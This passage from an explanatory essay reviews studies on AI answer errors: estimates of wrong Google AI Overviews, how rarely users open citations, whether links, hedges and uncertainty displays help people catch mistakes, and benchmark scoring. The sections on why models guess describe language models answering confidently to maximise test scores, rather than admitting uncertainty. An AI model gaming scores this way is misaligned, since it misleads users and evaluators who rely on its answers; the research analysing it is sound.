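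The objection about realism is stronger. Ortiz's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* reports that OpenAI kept only questions that had made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate, and that the computer scientist Maarten Sap called Google's point "somewhat valid". Everyday questions are probably easier, so the real error rate is probably lower. Obscure questions may also have fewer good pages to cite. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that the study didn't test whether ordinary search results would have given people better answers.

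### Tens of millions of wrong answers an hour

The *Times* report says Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, so if every search produced an overview and 9% of overviews were wrong, there would be about 51 million errors an hour. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) assumes that half of searches produce an overview, which gives about 26 million.

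Probably fewer than half of searches produce an AI overview. Li and Aral (2025) ran 11,372 queries through Google in late 2024 for *Human Trust in AI Search* and got an overview for 42% of them in the US. But two thirds of their queries were questions, and across seven countries, overviews appeared for 49% of questions, 16% of statements and only 4% of searches for a particular website. If one search in five produced an overview and 2% of those were wrong, there would be about 2.3 million errors an hour. That is still a lot, though a small fraction of the headline figure, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the overview rate and the error rate, neither of which Google has published.

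These estimates don't measure how many errors mislead users, since some users ignore the overview and others notice the mistake. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and read that there were no credible reports of his death. A *Daily Mail* headline about the mystery surrounding Hogan's death appeared directly below.

### How often users open the sources

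Punwasi could see the contradiction without clicking a link, and most users don't click. Chandler cites 2025 Pew Research Center data showing that people who saw an AI summary on Google clicked a link inside it in 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

People click citations more often when a researcher asks them to judge the answers, but still not often. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. The sample is too small for the exact rates to be reliable.

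A low rate of clicking isn't necessarily a problem, since many searches don't matter enough to justify a check. But it limits what citations can do. The share of errors that users catch by reading sources is

share of errors for which they open a source × share they catch when they do.

If people open a source for 10% of wrong answers and catch 80% of the errors when they do, they catch 8% of all errors. If they open sources at the 1% rate in the Pew data, they would catch at most 1% of errors, even if checking a source always revealed the error.

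### Links and trust

If people rarely open citations, citations may mainly make answers look reliable. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* with 303 people, who each asked a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five per answer. For some of those who saw citations, the researchers replaced the relevant links with random ones from other participants' questions.

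Ding and colleagues found that average trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. They report that even random citations raised trust, but their evidence for this is weak. In their regression, citations added 0.39 points, but this gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. Random citations therefore raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with none, and a rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that this could easily be chance.

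Participants checked the citations for only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. Checking meant hovering over a citation to see its web address, not reading the page. When people checked random citations, the answers scored 7.55, which was not significantly different from answers with no citations. Seeing an irrelevant address may therefore have been enough to cancel the benefit of having a citation. However, trust in the following answers didn't fall significantly. People also gave lower ratings to answers they had checked, but they may have checked those answers because they already doubted them.

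Li and Aral ran a much larger experiment in early 2024, with 4,927 people chosen to resemble the US adult population. Participants read Google's AI answers to nine questions on topics such as gun control and vaccines, and rated each on a seven-point scale. Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points. Replacing one link in an answer with a broken or irrelevant one made no significant difference.

Both effects are small. The flawed answers in Li and Aral's experiment also kept their other links, so the experiment tests whether people notice one bad link among several, not whether they trust an answer whose sources are all worthless. Participants spent about six seconds longer on each answer with links, but the researchers found no evidence that the extra time helped them notice the bad ones.

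Neither experiment can show whether citations help people catch false answers. Li and Aral changed the links but not the text, and Ding and colleagues didn't record whether the chatbot's answers were right. If the answers were mostly accurate, more trust in them could be an improvement.

### Sources and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured how people responded to wrong AI answers. They gave 308 US adults eight difficult two-choice questions each, along with answers from an invented AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. All the links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate.

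| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

(People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

With links alone, people accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. But they still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers, and they were more confident in their final answers when links were present, even when Theta was wrong. Links can therefore raise confidence while helping people reject more wrong answers, so the rise in trust that Ding, Li and their colleagues found doesn't show that citations do harm.

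Chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the most realistic comparison is between the last two rows. Adding links to explained answers cut the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 83% to 77%. Removing the explanation and keeping the links would cut that share to 68%, but people would also reject more right answers. Assuming people respond the same way at other error rates, removing the explanation would lead to more correct decisions only if the AI was wrong more than about 43% of the time.

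In this experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Careful people may be more likely to click, which could explain part of the gap. More surprisingly, 63% of those who clicked still got the wrong answer, although they had opened a relevant page. They may have missed the right passage or stopped reading too early.

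Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so the error was visible without any source. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People accepted 70% of the self-contradictory answers and 83% of the consistent ones. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have made people doubt the answers.

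### The argument from verifiability

The best argument for citations is that they can make an answer much easier to check than to work out. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an AI's explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. In their maze example, finding a way through may take a long time, but if the AI draws a path, anyone can quickly check whether it crosses a wall.

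They tabulated 29 results from earlier research on people making decisions with AI advice. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and possibly not because of the explanations, since people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also did better than either alone. Most of the 24 explanations described how the AI had reached its decision, for example by highlighting the words that had influenced it.

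Fok and Weld give the quoted passage as a rare example of a written explanation that works. If a chatbot says that Einstein was born in Ulm and quotes a supporting sentence from a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can check the answer in seconds. This works for a simple fact from a source the reader already trusts, but no single sentence can prove a claim that summarises a whole report.

A claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it, just as a maze can have a solution even if a proposed path crosses a wall. In Oumi's second round, about half of all overviews were correct but not fully supported. A good citation can therefore confirm an answer quickly, but a user who finds a bad one has to start the search again.

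Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people check more when checking is easier. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that sometimes gave the wrong exit. On hard mazes, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer, but on easy mazes explanations made no difference. Overreliance also fell when explanations were easier to follow and when people were paid more for correct answers.

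This suggests that people skip citations partly because following them is too much work for what they expect to gain. A link to a long page saves the user from searching for a source but not from reading it, and for a short factual claim, that may take longer than looking up the fact. But these results come from mazes, where people can see for themselves whether a path works, while someone who checks a chatbot's citation also has to decide whether to believe the source.

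### Quoted passages and automatic checks

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of quoted passages. The study asked 162 US adults to judge whether each of 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals was correct. On average, 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group could open the full article, another could open the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third could open an AI-written explanation of why the answer was right or wrong.

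Irons and colleagues report how often each group accepted answers and how often it judged them correctly. The numbers of escaped errors and wrongly rejected answers follow from those two figures. If A is the share of answers accepted, C the share judged correctly and w the share that are wrong, then the share of wrong answers that people accepted is

(A − C + w) ÷ 2w.

| Support | Time per answer | Errors caught | Escaped errors per 100 answers | Correct answers rejected per 100 answers |
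|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 8 | 6 |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 6 | 11 |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 41% | 18 | 1 |

People spent 13 fewer seconds on each answer with the paragraphs than with the full article, and they caught at least as many errors. But they also rejected nearly twice as many correct answers, perhaps because the paragraphs sometimes left out information needed to confirm an answer. These wrong rejections matter more when errors are rare. When 30 of every 100 answers were wrong, people using the paragraphs missed two fewer errors but rejected five more correct answers. If only one in 100 were wrong, the same rates would mean one fewer missed error and about 100 more rejected correct answers in about 1,400 answers.

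People who saw the AI explanation were fastest and missed the most errors. They also placed more trust than the other groups in the AI that had produced the answers. But the researchers had told the explaining model to justify each answer, right or wrong, while telling participants that a different AI would check the answer. The result therefore applies to explanations that defend an answer, not to every kind of AI check.

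An explanation can also discourage people from looking at the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a study in which people judged claims with an AI's help and could easily inspect the evidence. They relied on the evidence in every condition, but used it less often when they also had an AI-written explanation. They returned to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed, but a plausible fabrication wouldn't prompt them to check.

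Participants in Irons and colleagues' experiment knew that their job was to find errors, and the researchers excluded people who barely opened the supporting material. The 81% detection rate therefore applies to people who check. For ordinary users to come close to that rate, a chatbot would probably have to show the supporting passage next to the claim, without requiring a click, much as the *Daily Mail* headline appeared below Google's answer about Hogan.

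Citations can also point to the analysis behind a claim rather than a web page. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a data-analysis chatbot that lets users hover over a claim to see the steps and results behind it. The researchers ran two experiments with 90 people each. In the one where some claims contained planted errors, people seemed to rate the wrong claims as less accurate when they had these citations than when they had computer code or no explanation.

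Software such as Oumi's HallOumi can also do a first check by comparing each sentence with the cited text, labeling it as supported or not, and explaining the decision. A chatbot could show these labels to users, but at the rate Oumi found in Google's overviews, it would flag one claim in three, and most of the flagged claims might still be true. Users would probably learn to ignore the flags. Running the check before the user sees the answer would make more sense, because the system could then find a better source or remove the sentence. The remaining flags would be rarer and more useful. The check would still miss Germain's championship, because his blog post fully supported the claim.

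### Counting escaped errors

A trial could settle whether citations help users catch fabrications by giving people an AI system for real work and randomly varying how its answers are cited, such as with no citations, ordinary links, or quoted passages beside each claim. The researchers would count the false statements left in the finished work. They would also need to record the time people spent and the correct statements they removed, because a design that made people reject everything would leave no errors.

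A study of whether citations help users catch fabrications should include false statements with no source, some with a source that doesn't support them, and some with a source that is itself wrong. Quoted passages might help users a great deal in catching unsupported claims, but also make them more likely to believe a false source. Averaging the results over all three kinds could hide both effects.

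Such a trial would need about 360 errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60% in the share of errors that users miss, assuming that the errors are independent. That takes around 4,000 answers per group if 9% of answers are wrong, and 36,000 if 1% are.

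## Whether showing uncertainty helps users decide when to check

Citations leave users to decide which answers to check, and most users check very few. If a system marked the answers it was most likely to get wrong, users could check those and accept the rest. The mark could be a percentage, a phrase such as "I'm not sure" or a highlighted word. The system could also go further and abstain, which leaves the user with no answer to accept.

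### What makes a mark informative

A perfectly calibrated model is right on 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence. The table compares two hypothetical models.

| Stated confidence | Share correct, calibrated model | Share correct, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 95% | 70% |

Someone who accepts every answer that a model gives with 95% confidence will accept a false one 5% of the time with the first model and 30% of the time with the second.

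To help users choose which answers to check, a model's confidence has to be well calibrated and also lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A model that is right 96% of the time and gives every answer 96% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its percentages which answers to check.

A warning on every answer has the same problem. Suppose a share r of answers is wrong, and a warning appears on a share w of the wrong answers and a share c of the right ones. The chance that an answer with a warning is wrong is

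rw ÷ (rw + (1 − r)c).

The warning "AI can make mistakes" appears under every answer, so w and c are both 1 and the formula gives r, the error rate the user started with. This may be one reason people surveyed by Kelley and colleagues found general warnings unhelpful.

### Why models guess

Models could abstain when they are likely to be wrong, but most tests discourage it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that when a test counts only right answers, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A model that guesses an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining. Developers who select models by their test scores will tend to choose ones that guess.

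*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's post, examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". It also argues that some false statements are to be expected after the first stage of training, even if the training text contains no errors. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will invent at least about 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but the tests reward guessing.

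OpenAI illustrates the problem by comparing gpt-5-thinking-mini's SimpleQA results with those of o4-mini, another small model.

| Share of all questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The older model, o4-mini, ranks first by accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. Out of every hundred questions, it attempted 51 more and got two more right.

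### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests take points away for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)L

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the test should therefore set the penalty at

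L = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, which the 2025 paper misprints as 2. At exactly 75% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points, the same as for abstaining.

Applying the rule to OpenAI's two models gives these scores per 100 questions:

| Penalty | Answering pays above | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
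| 0 | 0% | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 |

Any penalty above about 0.04 points puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead, but with a penalty of 1 or 3, both models do worse than one that never answers. The comparison is slightly unfair, because neither model had instructions about a penalty, and they might have abstained more if they had. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the penalty. Stating it also lets a test use different penalties for different stakes, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how many people a lift can carry.

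### What changed in 2026

Some new tests penalize wrong answers or give credit for abstaining, but most established ones don't. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) describes four that still give no credit for abstaining: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. All four date from 2019–2021, so they are weak evidence of how developers choose models today. But the 2025 list of ten tests included newer ones such as SWE-bench, which has models fix software and also gave no credit for abstaining.

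The net score on AA-Omniscience is right answers minus wrong ones, so answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), an evaluation of products that answer questions from a collection of documents, deducts 4 points for each wrong answer, which raises the threshold to 80%. The products are given no information about the penalty, so the evaluation measures how they behave as sold.

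A badly chosen scoring rule can still reward guessing. *VB* (2026), a test of whether models can judge what is visible in an image, gives 0.25 points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. A right answer earns the model's stated confidence, so 85% confidence earns 0.85 points. Because there are only two possible answers, a model that guesses at random and always states 100% confidence will average 0.5 points, twice the score for abstaining.

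Stating the penalty for wrong answers does affect the largest models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough to avoid scoring below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A score below zero means that a model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it answered at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

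The researchers also tried asking each model twice and having it abstain if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also withheld some right answers, which lowered accuracy on the ordinary test. When the scoring was stated, the method raised every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have rejected it, even though it made the models more reliable.

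Small models respond much less sensibly. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3–8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91% at a 75% threshold. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than a percentage point. Because the rate depended on the wording and hardly at all on the threshold, a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model abstains on the right questions.

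Moon also tried correcting the models' confidence using questions with known answers, then having a separate program decide when to abstain. When corrections based on one set of trivia questions were applied to another, this method did worse at the 75% threshold than simply offering the models "I abstain" as an answer, so a confidence percentage that is accurate for one kind of question may be misleading for another.

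Training models to follow the rule is also difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt left hallucination rates largely unchanged whatever the target. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that the scoring rule is only an incentive and doesn't ensure that a model has a good estimate of its chance of being right.

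Still, the 2025 paper went too far in arguing that only changing the main tests could solve the problem. The two Gemini 4 models with hallucination rates of 4% on AA-Omniscience rarely guess on that test, although most of the main tests apparently still reward guessing.

### What readers infer from an answer

A model's internal confidence helps users only if it reaches them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that information is lost by asking 301 people in the US to estimate the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini were right. Participants read each answer with an explanation but didn't see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

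The researchers then compared right and wrong answers in pairs. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer in 75–78% of pairs. Readers who saw ordinary explanations gave the right answer the higher estimate in only about 59–60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. So the models' internal confidence contained useful information about their errors, but their explanations conveyed very little of it. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

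Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers adjusted their estimates accordingly. When the researchers selected the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, readers made estimates that were closer to the truth and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so knowing that an answer was doubtful did little to help them find a better one. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

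The exact phrase matters too. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% after "I'm quite sure it's". Few writers would expect "pretty" and "quite" to differ so much. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so some of the gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" could be chance. Stating confidence as a percentage would avoid the ambiguity of these phrases, provided the percentage was accurate.

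### Hedges when people can check

Showing uncertainty should be more useful when people can look things up. In a September 2023 experiment, 404 people in the US answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Most of them also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. For some participants, some of these answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that". Others saw an impersonal hedge, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

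People who saw first-person hedges got 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% for people whose AI never hedged. People who saw impersonal hedges got 68%, which was not a significant improvement. In this case, a few words of first-person hedging reduced overreliance and improved decisions. But people with no AI did at least as well, at 74%, because the AI was wrong so often.

The hedges also made people reject some right answers. The table shows how often people in the two hedging groups answered correctly.

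| AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge was associated with user accuracy 3 percentage points lower when the AI was right and 8.4 points higher when it was wrong. If those differences held at other error rates, the hedge would improve overall accuracy only if more than 26% of the hedged answers were wrong (3 ÷ 11.4). For the impersonal hedge, the threshold is 43%. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis. But an AI that is wrong 4% of the time would clearly have to hedge selectively on answers that are more likely to be wrong, because hedging at random would lower users' overall accuracy.

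Critics can also point out that people often ignored the hedges. In the first-person group, people agreed with 73% of the hedged answers and 80% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. "I'm not sure" had a far stronger effect in *Relying on the Unreliable*. Copilot's hedges may have had less effect because a full explanation with links followed them and restored people's confidence.

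People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, averaging 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for people who saw none. One participant complained that the AI was "very non-committal". A developer whose chatbot hedges or abstains more could lose users to a rival that always answers, even if the rival is wrong more often.

Users' preferences may also have little to do with accuracy. In another experiment, 156 people played the word-guessing game Codenames with help from a simulated language model. They trusted the model more, were more satisfied and performed better when it expressed medium uncertainty than when it expressed high or low uncertainty, whether or not its advice was accurate. A developer who tuned a chatbot to please users might therefore make it sound moderately unsure about everything, which would be as uninformative as a general warning.

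### Highlighted words and reasoning steps

A long answer can be mostly right but wrong in one detail, so one hedge for the whole answer may be too crude. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) adapted the design of the 2023 experiment to compare more detailed displays. They gave 192 people with degrees eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other three saw either a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or uncertain words shaded in red.

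| Display | Agreed with the AI | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 34% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | no significant change | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 67% | 25% | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | no significant change | 65% |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. Shading words made people agree with the AI more often, which is the opposite of what a warning should do. One explanation is that people took the unshaded words as confirmed.

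The shading also reflected how unlikely each word was according to the model, rather than the risk of error. If "began" and "started" fit equally well, the model might give each a probability of 50%, and the word it chose would look doubtful even in a true sentence. An invented number, however, can have a high probability. Highlighting based on an estimate of whether each statement is true may work better. Do et al. reported in 2024 that such highlighting made answers easier to check, though it also raised trust.

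When people saw scores for each reasoning step, they searched less and clicked fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues see this as a shift from independent fact-checking towards relying on the AI. But people in this group searched on 34% of questions when the AI was wrong and only 16% when it was right, while people without a display showed no significant difference. The scores therefore seem to have prevented mostly unnecessary searches, as a display should. The result is still disappointing because the better-aimed searches did not lead to more correct answers.

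The researchers wanted to test the uncertainty scores that models really produce, so they didn't select answers with good scores. GPT-4o mini is also an old model. Better scores might have helped more, so the experiment is stronger evidence against those displays than against showing uncertainty in general.

### The error without a mark

Errors a model makes with high confidence are the hardest for any uncertainty display to flag. Asking a model the same question twice can expose a random guess. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. But repeating a question would expose few errors like GPT-6.2 Astra's failures on simple tasks, because the model nearly always made the same error again.

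Suppose 100 answers contain 4 errors, and a display marks 10 answers as uncertain, including 3 of the wrong ones. Without the display, each answer has a 4% chance of being wrong. With it, the chance is 30% for a marked answer and 1.1% (1 in 90) for an unmarked one, so the wrong answer left unmarked looks almost four times as safe as before.

When a display marks uncertain answers, the user will sensibly spend less time checking an unmarked one. In Lijo's example, where a missed error wastes ten hours, the best checking time without the display is 7.8 minutes for every answer. With the display, it is 17.8 minutes for a marked answer and 1.4 minutes for an unmarked one. The chance of catching an error in an unmarked answer therefore falls from 79% to 24%.

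The user still gains overall, because the marked errors become much easier to catch. Problems arise when the display is worse than the user thinks. The invented display separates right answers from wrong ones far better than the internal confidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured. If it did so only as well as GPT-4o mini's confidence, its ten marks would include about 1.6 of the 4 errors, using the same bell-curve model as for Dong and colleagues' experts. The table gives the totals for 100 answers, including repairs.

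| Display and checking | Time spent checking | Escaped errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display, best checking | 12.9 hours | 0.85 | 21.9 hours |
| Marks 3 of 4 errors, best checking | 5.0 hours | 0.85 | 14.0 hours |
| Marks 3 of 4 errors, user skips unmarked answers | 3.0 hours | 1.08 | 14.3 hours |
| Marks 1.6 of 4 errors, user skips unmarked answers | 2.4 hours | 2.48 | 27.5 hours |

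Never checking unmarked answers does almost no extra harm with the good display, but it leaves users of the weaker one worse off than if they had no display. Users can't easily tell which kind they have, because both mark ten answers and both expose some real errors.

As with more accurate systems, careful checkers have the most to lose. Suppose users check only marked answers. Someone who used to catch 10% of errors would catch 20% with the weaker display, which marks 40% of errors, if they caught half of the marked ones. An editor who used to catch 90% would save time but miss more errors with either display.

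Marks also become less reliable as the system improves, just as the teaching experts' objections would. If the share of wrong answers fell from 4% to 1%, and the good display still marked 75% of wrong answers and about 7% of right ones, the share of its marks that were on wrong answers would drop from 30% to about 9%.

### A trial with random marks

These experiments used AI answers that were wrong about 37–50% of the time, and each person took part in a single session. A field trial would have to follow people through their ordinary work long enough for them to learn whether the uncertainty marks are worth heeding. One group would see no marks, another would see real ones, and a third would see the same number placed at random. If random marks reduced errors as much as real ones, the benefit would come from slowing people down rather than from showing them the model's confidence.

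The researchers would need to count escaped errors separately for marked and unmarked answers, along with the right answers that people rejected. They should also decide beforehand how to weigh escaped errors against wrong rejections. If an escaped error wastes ten hours and a wrong rejection wastes ten minutes, preventing one error is worth up to 60 wrong rejections. Preventing a bad film recommendation might not be worth even one. Recording how many people turned the marks off or switched to another chatbot would also help, since a display that drives people to a less cautious product could let more errors escape.
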